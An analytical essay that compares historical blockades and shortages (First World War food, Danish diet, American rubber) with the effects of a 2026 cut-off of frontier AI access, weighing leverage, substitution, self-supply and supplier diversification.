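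An advocate who blames every Chinese success on a loophole is hard to prove wrong, but Feith makes one testable claim, that controls work best where they hit a real chokepoint. His main example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind, which the United States and the Netherlands have kept from China since 2019.

Feith also answers the objection that controls only push China to build its own industry. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. In his view, Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, and selling it chips would speed up the effort. He treats Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs that the policy is "biting".

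Feith's argument does not require China to concede anything, because he wants to slow a competitor and counts every year of delay as a gain. A government that wanted concessions would have a better chance against a state with no frontier models or chip factories. The Trump administration has already treated access as something to trade, in its chip deals with the Gulf states. Unlike cotton, models quickly become outdated, so the supplier's leverage grows after a cut-off without any further action.

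### Substitution and adaptation

The economist Mancur Olson asked in the 1960s why blockades and bombing had so often disappointed the people who planned them. He answered that a rich economy puts even an "essential" good to many inessential uses and can give those up first. Mark Harrison, an economic historian at Warwick, builds on this in VoxEU's *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson*, arguing that the target loses only what it costs to adapt, which is generally less than the value of everything it used to do with the missing good.

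Neither man thought cut-offs were useless. Olson expected substitution to work mainly for wealthy economies that had lost only part of their supply and still had enough for their most important uses. A poor country, or one that loses nearly all its supply, is much less able to adjust.

In *Economic Warfare*, Harrison (2023) concludes from the world wars that modern economies are resilient, that economic warfare acts slowly but is powerful in the end, and that the threat of it is also powerful, though not always in the way those making it hoped. Broadberry and Harrison explain that it is slow because an army fights with the weapons it already has, and a cut-off reduces only those it can make or replace later. Economic pressure is therefore suited to long wars of attrition. In their reading of three centuries of cases, it worked best alongside military force or a credible threat of it, and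 was ineffective without either.

Broadberry and Harrison ask whether economic pressure can defeat an enemy or change its policy, and a slow loss of strength seldom does either by itself. That conclusion is less of a problem than it may seem for Feith, who would be satisfied with the slow loss. It is a more serious objection to anyone who hopes to win political concessions in peacetime by threatening to withdraw AI. Harrison also warns that a state facing severe economic measures may decide to fight before they take full effect.

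Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make the main argument of this kind about AI in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, published on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned. They argue that chip controls may have sped up the erosion of the American lead by forcing Chinese laboratories to build cheaper models on fewer chips. The laboratories then gave many of those models away.

Graylin and Rosenwasser are at least as worried about countries that Washington was not trying to hurt. They write that when access can vanish overnight, every foreign government and business learns that depending on American AI is a risk. The obvious alternatives are open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The day after the June order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it as access without borders. On this reasoning, a supplier loses its leverage by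 using it, because customers it never targeted also leave.

They identify two further weaknesses on the supplier's side. Foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories, so a ban on foreign nationals shuts out many of the people who build the models. China also leads in batteries, power generation, robotics and rare-earth refining, which American export controls cannot restrict. Even so, they accept that the fear of hostile actors obtaining a model with strong hacking abilities deserves fair consideration.

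Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) gives three reasons why chips will not remain a chokepoint for long. Demand for AI is so strong that smugglers and middlemen will find ways round the rules. Better algorithms and model designs let developers do more with the same chips. And a country's gains depend increasingly on how widely its firms and offices use AI, for which a smaller model may be good enough. Chatham House accepts, however, that controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

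The institute still wants governments to keep control, by working with allies to apply several layers of restriction that cover large training runs, the use of finished models and access through the cloud. An adversary could get round any one of these but would find it much harder to get round all of them at once. Feith similarly wants controls on every layer, though he puts chips and the machines that make them first.

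The two Chatham House mechanisms that involve AI itself, better methods and wider use of smaller models, take time to develop. Olson's mechanism works faster, because people can drop the less important uses of a scarce good at once. A ministry that lost its best model could stop using AI to summarise meetings and save its remaining AI capacity for defending its networks. How much this would help depends on whether the important work needed the best model.

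### Self-supply

The blockade of Germany in the First World War made a strong impression on later governments. Adolf Hitler's secret memorandum of August 1936, which led to the Four Year Plan, demanded that Germany make its own fuel and rubber whatever the cost. Italy proclaimed a policy of self-sufficiency the same year, after the League of Nations imposed sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia. Both policies were part of preparing for war. Hitler called for new territory as the lasting answer to Germany's shortages, and the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that fear of sanctions encouraged such conquest.

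John Maynard Keynes made a peaceful and more persuasive case for self-sufficiency in his 1933 essay *National Self-Sufficiency*. He had once believed in free trade almost as a moral law, but he came to doubt that economic ties kept the peace, and thought that governments needed freedom from outside economic pressure to try new policies at home. He also thought that self-sufficiency had become less expensive, since most countries could by then run modern factories with nearly equal efficiency. It would still cost something, but a rich country might be able to afford it. He advised countries to "let goods be homespun whenever it is reasonably and conveniently possible", and warned against doing it in haste.

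Keynes made an exception for ideas, knowledge and science, which he wanted to remain international. AI is hard to classify in this way because published weights spread much as knowledge does, while a hosted model is closer to an imported good that the buyer must keep buying.

The June order gave the argument new supporters. The next day, Euronews published *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) with "wake-up call" in the headline. Two days after the order, Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) reported that people in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, had proposed a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year. Others in the debate wanted India to adopt open-source and Chinese models, which is substitution and would not make the country self-sufficient.

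Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes national projects already under way in South Korea and Japan. The South Korean government supports groups of Korean companies that compete to build general-purpose models. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots, factories and other physical systems.

The case for such projects is that the supplier's government can override any promise the supplier makes, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Being an ally gave no protection. A state cannot train engineers or build data centres in the weeks after a cut-off, so it has to begin while relations are good and the expense looks unnecessary. The money is like defence spending, which a government doesn't judge by whether a war broke out.

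The home-made model also needs only to be good enough to keep hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces working, not the best in the world, and the cost of reaching any level of ability is falling quickly. Even in the United States, the largest supplier, the House committees that worry about Chinese open-weight models take a similar view.

Self-supply is difficult because it may have to extend down the supply chain to chips. Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it remains exposed to American law. Owning the chips gives Japan time, which is enough if a cut-off is short but not if frontier models advance far beyond Japan's in the meantime.

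### Bargaining and a spread of suppliers

In 1913 the Royal Navy was giving up Welsh coal for oil, almost all of which came from abroad. Winston Churchill, then the navy's political head, told the House of Commons that "safety and certainty in oil lie in variety and variety alone." He did not want Britain to depend on any single country, route or field. The next year the government bought a controlling share in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company and signed a long-term contract for fuel. It had no hope of making Britain self-sufficient in oil, so it tried to ensure that losing any one seller would not be ruinous.

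Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* gives the most detailed version of this argument as it applies to AI. Leicht thinks middle powers, meaning countries with sizeable economies other than the United States and China, need frontier AI because small differences in quality may decide who wins. Firms with weaker models could lose their markets. Government offices could be overwhelmed by legal claims and filings written by other people's AI, and attackers will have models close to the frontier.

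Leicht is equally sure that middle powers can't build such AI themselves, since the leaders' data centres are growing faster than any rival's plans. Spending figures support his view. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and India's proposed fund would amount to less than 1 percent of that per year.

He regards a national champion as worse than a waste of money. A country that has ignored AI may change course after a shock, but one that has put a few hundred million into a national model will be told that the model is nearly good enough, and will wait another year. Its government may also protect the investment by making civil servants and businesses use an inferior product. Open-weight models don't reassure him either, because they are usually a generation behind and their makers may stop publishing them.

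Leicht would have governments negotiate with the leading developers for whole economies, so that ministries and firms don't each depend on a company's standard terms. What such an agreement needs to contain depends on the danger:

- **Price rises.** An exporter may behave like an ordinary software company and charge more each year or keep back its best version. A customer who can switch has enough protection.
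- **Rationing.** An exporter may behave like OPEC and restrict supply, perhaps because it wants the chips for its own training runs. Buying from data centres in several countries helps, as does some compute at home.
- **A complete cut-off.** An exporter may behave like Russia and turn off the supply. Leicht accepts that no country can remove this risk at a bearable price. He would keep the most sensitive government work on national infrastructure, and have allies share a weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback.

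He expects a complete cut-off to be very rare, because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. But this prospect restrains a government only if it considers the harm to foreign customers before it acts, and there is little sign that officials did so in June.

Other writers rely less on contracts and more on the ability to switch. Ito (2026), in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership*, argues that restricting one model loses much of its strategic value if users can easily move to another, so having several suppliers deters coercion. He also wants governments to be able to test models through AI safety institutes and cyber-security agencies, because a state needs to judge its alternatives before it can choose between them. Ito has a commercial interest in the argument, as he is co-founder and chairman of Sakana AI, a Japanese company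 that advertises a model of its own as free from export-control risk.

Brookings recommends that middle powers pool what requires scale, such as large training runs and computing infrastructure, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. It also proposes joint stocks of advanced chips and open-weight models as a fallback. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four possible strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI powers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several countries.

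These authors disagree about how hard middle powers should bargain. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography systems, memory chips and materials that the American AI industry needs. Leicht wants middle powers to use their control of such goods aggressively. Brookings advises against using these goods to apply pressure, arguing that this would provoke the confrontation middle powers hope to avoid. It counts on mutual dependence to restrain both sides.

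Bargaining for access can also conflict with using several suppliers. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on secure AI supply chains, and Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed its declaration. In August, Reuters reported a draft State Department letter under which signatories could not also belong to "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. A supplier that enforced such a condition would be offering customers access in return for giving up some of the alternatives that make them safe.

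### Where the views part

The four views differ on five questions: how much harm a shortage does, whether the denied state can make or find a substitute, whether a cut-off wins concessions, which precautions are worth taking, and how cut-offs affect safety cooperation. Safety cooperation means joint work between states on AI dangers, such as shared testing and incident alerts.

The holders of these views have written least about safety cooperation. Feith treats keeping dangerous abilities from adversaries as a safety measure in itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to cooperate with China on risks they share, and argue that China already reviews models before release. Chatham House's April comment treats cooperation among allies as necessary for controls to work at all. The other entries in the table's safety cooperation row are inferences from each view's reasoning.

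| Question | Leverage | Substitution | Self-supply | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm does a shortage do? | Severe harm, which grows as the frontier moves on | Roughly the cost of adapting, which is higher for poor states and near-total cut-offs | Sudden and severe harm to a state with no models of its own | Serious harm to firms, government and security, but less with several suppliers |
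| Can the denied state find a substitute? | Only slowly, and a worse one, if the supplier closes loopholes | Usually, through thriftier use, better methods or other sellers | Yes, if it began to build one before the cut-off | Yes, by switching to another supplier, with a weaker fallback model in reserve |
| Does a cut-off win concessions? | Often from a state with no alternative; from a strong rival it wins time | Seldom, unless the stakes are low or military force backs it | Yes from dependent states, and no from those that supply themselves | Seldom, if the target can switch or has something the supplier needs |
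| Which precautions work? | Few that a target can take alone; the supplier should tighten controls with its allies | A flexible economy and open-weight models | National models, skilled people and chips bought in advance | Government-level contracts, easy switching and a small national core for sensitive work |
| What happens to safety cooperation? | The supplier's lead lets it set the terms | It suffers, as other states move to AI beyond the supplier's reach and doubt its safety reasons | It involves more states that make advanced models, each wary of outside limits | It can improve, if access agreements include shared testing and incident alerts |

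## How much harm a shortage does: the food blockades

Food is a hard test of the claim that a country can get by without an essential good, because people can't stop eating until supplies return. In the First World War, Britain and Germany each tried to cut off the other's imports. British civilians ate almost as much as before the war, while many Germans went hungry. Britain had seemed likely to starve first, because before the war its farmers produced only 35 percent of the calories its people ate, whereas German farmers produced about 80 percent of Germany's.

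### Hunger in Germany

Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, attribute Britain's greater dependence on imported food to trade policy. Britain had let in cheap foreign grain for decades, while Germany protected its farmers with tariffs that reached about 40 percent by 1913.

The 80 percent figure overstates how self-sufficient Germany was, because German farms depended partly on imports. The historian Alan Kramer writes in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade of Germany* that Germany imported about 6 million tons of animal feed a year and got all its natural nitrate, a fertiliser, from Chile. An expert commission calculated in December 1914 that imports provided 42 percent of the country's fats. The commission still concluded that Germany could hold out for many years if people changed what they ate.

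The Allies cut off these supplies gradually. At first they stopped only goods of military use, and from March 1915 they tried to stop all German trade. Food kept arriving through Germany's neutral neighbours until Allied pressure on those states, and America's entry into the war in 1917, largely closed that route. By 1917 German imports were 61 percent below their 1913 volume.

The German government began rationing grain in early 1915 and later extended rationing to most foods. The official ration fell to 1,344 calories a day by the autumn of 1916 and to as little as 1,100 by the summer of 1917, roughly half of what an adult needs. People made up some of the difference on the black market or from their own gardens. The table gives rations as a percentage of what Germans ate in peacetime, from figures that Broadberry and Vonyó reproduce.

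| Food | July 1916 to July 1917 | July 1917 to July 1918 | July to December 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 53 | 47 | 48 |
| Potatoes | 71 | 94 | 94 |
| Sugar | 49 | 56–67 | 80 |
| Meat | 31 | 20 | 12 |
| Butter | 22 | 21 | 28 |
| Vegetable fats | 39 | 41 | 17 |
| Eggs | 18 | 13 | 13 |

Germans remember the winter of 1916–17 as the "turnip winter", because potatoes ran short and people ate swedes instead. Potatoes and sugar became more plentiful afterwards, but meat became even scarcer. Kramer concludes that Germans had more calories in 1918 than in 1917 but a poorer diet, with less fat and protein.

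The economic historian Avner Offer measured the effect on health using deaths among women, which leaves out soldiers killed in battle. The German rate was 14.3 per 1,000 in 1913 and about 15.2 in each of the next three years. It then rose to 17.6 in 1917 and 21.6 in 1918. Influenza accounts for much of the 1918 increase, since the rate in England and Wales also jumped that year, by 3.2 per 1,000 against Germany's 4.0. The 1917 increase is clearer evidence of hunger, because the German rate rose by 2.4 that year while the English rate fell slightly.

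Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The German authorities claimed at the end of the war that the blockade had killed about 763,000 civilians. They blamed influenza for another 150,000 deaths, according to 1914-1918-online's article on German losses. Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000 deaths from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition, and Dublin Review of Books' *Starving Them Out* (2018) reports estimates as low as 400,000. Hunger killed mostly by leaving people too weak to survive disease, so every total depends on a guess about how many would have died anyway. The German authorities also had a motive to choose a high figure and blame the enemy for all of it, because they were about to negotiate peace.

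### Cox's measurements of schoolchildren

Mary Elisabeth Cox's *War, Blockades, and Hunger* (2013) draws on a forgotten collection of German school records. These are better evidence of mass hunger than German claims, which critics had dismissed as propaganda, or wartime diaries, which came mostly from the well-off. School doctors, or teachers they had trained, weighed and measured pupils aged 6 to 20 every year from 1914 to 1924, except in 1915. The collection contains 2,426 group averages, based on 590,088 individual measurements from most of the larger German states.

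German schools of the time divided children by their parents' wealth, so Cox could sort ten types of school into working, middle and upper class. She then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how children measured in each year differed from children of the same age, sex, region and class in 1914.

Children were significantly shorter than the 1914 standard in every year from 1917 to 1922. The height gap was widest in 1918, at 1.8 centimetres, and weight was lowest in 1919, at 0.57 kilograms below 1914. Children stop gaining weight soon after food runs short, but Cox assumes that hunger takes about a year to affect height. A child who has missed a year's growth also starts the next year behind. Teenage boys did worse than girls, probably because they need about a third more calories.

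Working-class children suffered most. They were already about 5 centimetres shorter than upper-class children before the war, and their height for their age reached its lowest point in 1918, when that of children from richer families improved slightly. Cox takes this improvement as a sign that richer families were buying food on the black market. Working-class children also recovered first, and she thinks foreign food aid helped. By 1924 children overall were 1.4 centimetres taller and 2.9 kilograms heavier than in 1914.

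This is strong evidence that the hunger was real and reached children all over Germany. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because all the children lived under both the blockade and a war economy. The baseline is also a single year, and group averages hide the worst-off children in each school.

### Why Germans went hungry

Cox attributes the harm she measured to the blockade. Broadberry and Vonyó separate the blockade's effect from other causes. German farms had supplied 80 percent of the country's food before the war, and their output fell by 40 percent between 1913 and 1918, which removed 32 percent of the pre-war supply. Imports had provided the other 20 percent and fell by 61 percent, which removed about 12 percent more. By this calculation, the loss of imports caused 27.6 percent of the total shortfall. Their lowest estimate of that share is 17.5 percent.

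Harrison gets a similar result for 1917. He estimates that Germany's food supply fell from 90 trillion calories in 1913 to 51 trillion, and that lower home production accounted for 29 trillion of the drop. He calls this more than three-quarters of the loss, though by his own figures it was 73 percent.

German farms produced less mainly because the army took their workers and horses. Two-thirds of the men who worked in agriculture became soldiers, and women, children, old men and prisoners of war could not fully replace them. Munitions factories took nitrates that would have fertilised the fields. Kramer reports that land under wheat shrank by 32 percent and land under potatoes by 31 percent.

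Government policy made matters worse. Officials capped the price of one food after another, and farmers responded by growing something else, selling on the black market or keeping their crops. In early 1915, on the advice of the same expert commission, the government had 9 million pigs slaughtered because they were eating grain that people could eat. This also left the fields short of manure.

The remaining food was badly shared. Soldiers at the front, farmers and the rich ate fairly well, while about two-thirds of civilians went short of food from 1915 on. During the turnip winter, farmers in regions with a surplus hoarded potatoes or fed them to livestock instead of sending them to the cities. Russia had been a large food exporter before the war, but its cities were also hungry by 1916 because of failures in transport, farm labour and rationing.

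Historians disagree about how much weight to give each cause. Offer argued that Germans ate less and were sometimes hungry but did not starve. In 2005 Broadberry and Harrison wrote that Germany still had enough food for everyone, but in the wrong places. Kramer thinks this is only partly right, because farms produced much less. He also objects to attributing every lost import to the blockade. Germany had bought much of its imported grain and feed from Russia and nearly half its oil-seeds from the British Empire, and both would have stopped selling to a wartime enemy even without a naval patrol. He concludes that the blockade and other Allied economic measures caused at most half of the damage that came from outside Germany, and that internal causes probably did more harm.

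Two other economic historians, Lance Davis and Stanley Engerman, documented how much trade got past the blockade. Denmark sent about 30 percent of its exports to Germany before the war and 59 percent in 1916. Harrison nonetheless cites them among writers who concluded that economic attack shortened a war. These findings are compatible because an army can run short of things other than food. Kramer believes that oil and industrial raw materials affected the military balance more than food did.

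The calculation by Broadberry and Vonyó has errors in both directions. It attributes the whole fall in farm output to Germany itself, although German farms were also short of imported feed and fertiliser. It also attributes every lost import to the blockade, including trade that ended because Germany was at war with the seller or could not pay. A share of about a quarter is therefore a reasonable but imprecise estimate.

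The share also understates how much the blockade contributed to the hunger. In December 1914 the nutritionist Max Rubner told the German parliament that a diet with less meat and fat could make up for nearly all the missing imports. He may well have been right about a 12 percent loss of supply on its own. But home production also fell by 32 percent, so the loss of imports took food from people who had already given up most of what they could spare. Harrison similarly writes that neither the blockade nor mobilisation would have been as powerful without the other.

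### Britain under submarine attack

In February 1917 German submarines began to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the German naval chief of staff, had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would frighten off at least two-fifths of neutral traffic, reduce Britain's shipping by 39 percent after five months, and force Britain to seek peace. The submarines exceeded his target for the first four months, sinking an average of 630,000 tons a month. The head of the Royal Navy warned the British war cabinet of disaster, but Britain did not starve or seek peace.

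Part of the explanation is military. From May 1917 the navy escorted merchant ships in groups, and 99 percent of the 16,693 ships that sailed this way arrived safely. American shipyards replaced many of the sunken ships. But Olson's *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) gives much of the credit to changes in how Britain used its ships and food.

The government brought in more food from North America and less from distant places such as Australia, so each ship could make more trips. North America's share of British imports by value rose from 25 percent in 1914 to 49 percent in 1918. Special battalions unloaded ships faster in port. Britain also put off construction and repairs, which freed shipping space that timber and iron would have taken up. Before the war it had added £77 million a year to its stock of buildings and equipment, at 1900 prices. In 1916 it let the stock run down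 by £28 million. Total imports fell from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917, and much of the drop was in goods other than food.

British farmers ploughed up grassland to plant grain and potatoes, which yield far more calories per acre than livestock. Parliament guaranteed minimum prices to encourage this. Home wheat production rose from 1.6 million tons in 1917 to 2.4 million in 1918, while pork production fell by half. Millers turned more of each grain into flour, and brewers received less grain. The state eventually bought and sold 85 percent of the country's food, but it subsidised bread and did not begin formal national rationing until July 1918.

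Broadberry and Vonyó measure food supply in calories per day for an adult man or the equivalent, who needs about 3,300. The British figure was 3,442 before the war and 3,320 in 1917, the worst year. In 1918 the British got 45 percent fewer calories from butcher's meat than before the war and 13 percent more from flour. Britain fed its people better than Germany did, although Britain imported most of its food and Germany grew most of its own.

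Britain had advantages that a state facing a complete cut-off would lack. It never lost access to North American grain or credit. It was also richer than Germany, so its people had more meat and beer to give up. The outcome was similar in the Second World War, according to VoxEU. By 1942 British food imports were half their level in the war's first nine months, yet calories per person stayed about the same and civilian death rates fell below those of 1939.

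### Denmark's change of diet

Denmark stayed neutral, but it normally imported more than half its bread grain and a lot of animal feed. American exports to Denmark fell from $55.9 million in the year to June 1916 to $5 million in the year to June 1918. Danish restrictions on food began in March 1917 and were severe by October.

*The Effect of Food Restriction During War on Mortality in Copenhagen*, by the physician Mikkel Hindhede, describes Denmark's response. Per head, Denmark had about half as much rye and potatoes as Germany and twice as many farm animals. The committee that divided the harvest gave barley to people instead of pigs, and many pigs starved. Bakers made a coarse bread from whole rye, wheat bran and barley meal. Distillers got no grain or potatoes, and brewers got half their usual grain. Most Danes lived on bread, porridge, potatoes, greens and milk.

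Hindhede then compared deaths among Copenhagen men aged 25 to 65, leaving out tuberculosis and epidemic diseases. The average from 1900 to 1916 was 109 deaths a year per 10,000 men. In the twelve months from October 1917 it was 72, a third lower. The death rate for all Danes fell to 10.4 per 1,000, against a previous low of 12.5. He calculated that this difference amounted to 6,300 lives saved.

Hindhede had promoted a low-protein diet since 1895, so he was not impartial. The figures cover only one year, because he stopped counting in October 1918 when the influenza epidemic struck. Danish men drank much less that year, which may explain much of the improvement. Hindhede admitted that this mattered but pointed out that the death rate had also fallen by 17 percent among women, who presumably already drank less. Losing most of its imported feed did no visible harm to Denmark's health, whatever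 the reason for the gain.

Hindhede doubted that anyone in Central Europe would have starved on the Danish diet. He probably overstated this, because Germany had lost 40 percent of its farm output and Denmark had not sent its farmers to the front. But both countries tried to feed people by keeping fewer pigs, and it worked much better in Denmark, where the grain reached bakeries.

### Olson's account of the loss

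The British and Danish cases fit Olson's argument that a country can give up the inessential uses of an essential good first. A country short of grain, for example, can keep making bread and cut back on pig feed and beer. The harm is the value of the uses given up plus the cost of switching. This total is usually much less than the average value of the good times the quantity lost.

Suppose a town has 100 tons of grain. It uses 50 tons for bread, worth 10 points per ton, 30 tons for pig feed, worth 4, and 20 tons for beer, worth 2, for a total of 660 points. The town then loses 40 tons. If it cuts every use by 40 percent, it loses 264 points. If it instead gives up all the beer and 20 tons of pig feed, it loses 40 + 80 = 120 points. Slaughtering pigs and converting the mills might add another 15, for a total of 135. But if the town loses 70 tons, it must give up all the beer and feed and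 20 tons of bread. Before counting the harm from switching, it then loses 360 points, three times the 120 it lost in the smaller shortage, although the amount of grain lost is less than twice as large.

Britain behaved roughly like the town that can choose. Germany did worse than the town that cuts every use equally, because farmers fed potatoes to animals while people in the cities lived on swedes. The German case adds another condition to Olson's wealth and partial loss, which is that a market or a ministry must be able to move what remains to the people who need it most.

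Broadberry and Harrison extend the theory over time. At first, a country facing a shortage runs down its stocks and drops its least valuable uses of the scarce good, so the cut-off seems to have no effect. If the shortage continues, the country has to cut more valuable uses. Governments generally protect the army, so civilians bear the growing harm until they can give up no more. The extended theory also implies a problem for states that prepare by reducing imports. Such a state stops importing the things it can most easily do without, which leaves only the imports it can't replace, so losing one more shipment does more harm than it would have before.

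In the opposing tradition, production needs fixed quantities of each input and stops when one is missing. Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, describe an economy in this way. Olson criticised planners who chose bombing targets on this assumption. The assumption is still fair for the first hours or days of a shortage, before anyone has changed how they work. Lambert believes the Admiralty's plan for a financial shock could have worked, which depends on how long this period lasts. Broadberry and Vonyó reply that Lambert underestimates how well Germany could adapt, and that the tighter blockade of later years did not bring the quick collapse its planners had expected.

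Harrison points out that the evidence on both sides is narrow. He estimates that at least 80 percent of what historians think they know about economic warfare comes from Germany between 1914 and 1945. The British and Danish food cases suggest that Germany's experience was far from typical.

### An invented example for AI

The same reasoning applies to a state that loses access to frontier AI. A hypothetical country uses frontier models for 100 equally valuable units of work, then loses access and has only an older model. The numbers in the table are made up to show the method and are not estimates of any real country's losses.

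| Kind of work | Units | Loss on the older model | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as summaries and translation | 80 | 5 percent | 4 |
| Demanding, such as complex software | 15 | 30 percent | 4.5 |
| Work that only the frontier model can do | 5 | 100 percent | 5 |
| Total | 100 | | 13.5 |

The country loses 13.5 percent of the value of its AI work, although it has lost all its frontier models. More than a third of that loss comes from the 5 units without a substitute, so the total depends heavily on their number. With 10 such units and 75 routine ones, the loss would rise to 18.25 percent. These figures leave out the losses from switching, which may be most of the harm in the first week. A country could reduce the loss, as Britain did, by moving skilled people from routine work to the demanding tasks.

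The result changes if the 5 units are cyber defence and the country is under attack, because cyber defence also protects the rest of the output. If attackers break in and stop a fifth of the remaining 86.5 units, the total loss is 13.5 + 17.3 = 30.8 units. If they stop half, it is 56.75. The size of the loss now also depends on the attackers, not only on the country's own choices. The attackers may still have frontier models, and the defenders may have only hours to adapt, whereas Britain had a growing season to plough its grassland.

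Tests of AI hacking ability suggest that an older or weaker model would be a poor replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government evaluation, in July 2026, of Kimi K3, the most capable open-weight model at the time. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests of building an attack on known software flaws, it never gained the most serious kind of control, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. The tests measured attack, but defenders need much the same skill to find their own flaws first. Open-weight models have improved since, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months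 behind on cyber* (October 2026) still reports a gap.

Woodward and Rogoyski see less present danger than these results might suggest. They call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", since most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. Organisations can fix those without a frontier model. In a country where they have done so, attackers could probably stop only a small share of work today, but that share would grow as their models improve.

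Who holds the remaining AI capacity would matter too. A country that fell back on an open-weight model would need chips to run it. The companies and ministries that owned data centres would be in the position of Germany's farmers, and might keep the chips for their own routine work while a hospital or power company had none. To get the smaller loss in the town's example, a government would need a way to move computing power to its most valuable uses. Unlike food, it can be moved over a network in seconds, if the owners agree or the law obliges them.

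### Evidence of harm from June 2026

The June 2026 cut-off was a mild test of this. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after only three days on sale, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept running. For most users, the loss was therefore similar to that for routine work in the table, plus the trouble of switching without warning.

The cyber-defenders who had just gained access to Mythos 5 probably had the most to lose. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that opposed the order, quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings behind it. She said the testers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask an AI, and that if defence was the aim, the government had "scored an own goal". This is one specialist's judgement, and R Street does not estimate the loss. If Anthropic was right that other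 public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, many defenders already had a substitute.

A longer or wider cut-off would be a harder test. If the order had covered every American developer, customers would have lost GPT-5.5 as well as Fable 5 and had to turn to Chinese models or to weights they already held. In June, users lost only a small part of their supply and could still buy substitutes, the situation in which Olson's theory predicts the least harm.

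## Whether a denied state can make or find a substitute

Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could move to another model because other firms were still selling. A state with no other seller has to live on what it already holds until it can replace the supply. It gets through if

stock ≥ monthly shortfall × months needed to replace the supply

The monthly shortfall is what the country needs each month minus what still arrives. A country with ten months' stock that needs eighteen months to build factories will run out eight months before they are ready, unless it uses less or builds faster. Factories rarely start at full output, so a more exact calculation adds up the shortfall month by month as new production grows.

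### American rubber after 1941

Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all of South-East Asia's rubber. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) reports that the United States lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply. About 70 percent of the country's rubber went into tyres, and no other material made a satisfactory tyre.

The American rubber stock peaked in April 1942 at 634,152 long tons (a long ton is 1,016 kilograms), after the last ships from Asia had arrived. The country had used 781,259 tons in 1941, or about 65,000 a month. At that rate, with 3 percent of the old supply still coming in, the stock would have shrunk by 63,000 tons a month and lasted ten months, until about February 1943. American factories made only 3,721 tons of GR-S, the main synthetic rubber, in all of 1942.

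The US government had to cut the rubber shortfall while it built synthetic rubber plants. In August 1942 President Roosevelt appointed a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch. *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) gave these figures for the eighteen months from July 1942.

| Rubber, July 1942 to the end of 1943 | Long tons |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 July 1942 | 578,000 |
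| Expected imports | 53,000 |
| Military and other essential needs | 842,000 |
| Gap for synthetic rubber to fill | 211,000 |

The needs in the table exclude tyres for private cars. They come to 47,000 tons a month, or 44,000 after imports, so the stock would have lasted thirteen months, until August 1943. Giving up tyres for private cars, the least essential use, had gained the country about half a year.

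Tyres on civilian cars contained about a million tons of rubber, more than the government's whole stock, and were wearing out eight times faster than owners could replace them. To save more rubber, the committee proposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which would make tyres last nearly 40 percent longer. It also proposed rationing petrol nationwide, although there was no national shortage, because that was the surest way to make people drive less.

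Other sources of rubber looked poor. Tapping wild trees in the Amazon would have meant moving nearly half a million people there. Reclaimed rubber was inferior, and expanding the plants that made it would take a year. The committee hoped for 425,000 tons of synthetic rubber by the end of 1943. It warned that a 120-day delay could cut this by more than half, and that with only 200,000 tons the country would run out of rubber.

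| Year | Output of GR-S, tons |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

These figures come from pslc.ws, a teaching site on polymers. Factories made roughly another 50,000 tons of neoprene and other synthetic types in 1943, bringing that year's total to about a tenth more than the gap in the committee's table. In April 1942 the commerce secretary, Jesse Jones, had forecast 300,000 tons for 1943 and 700,000 for 1944, according to *RUBBER SHORTAGE*, a newspaper report of the time. Production fell short of his forecast in 1943 and exceeded it in 1944.

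Even when synthetic rubber was plentiful, a shortage of natural rubber remained a danger, because manufacturers had to blend the two in almost every product. The stock of natural rubber had fallen to 93,650 tons by the end of 1944. Field concludes that the United States would have run out that year if a joint board with Britain had not diverted rubber from Ceylon, the one large Asian producer still in Allied hands. It would also have run out if the war had lasted into 1946. The synthetic rubber programme replaced most of the lost supply in about two years, and an ally's remaining plantations covered the rest.

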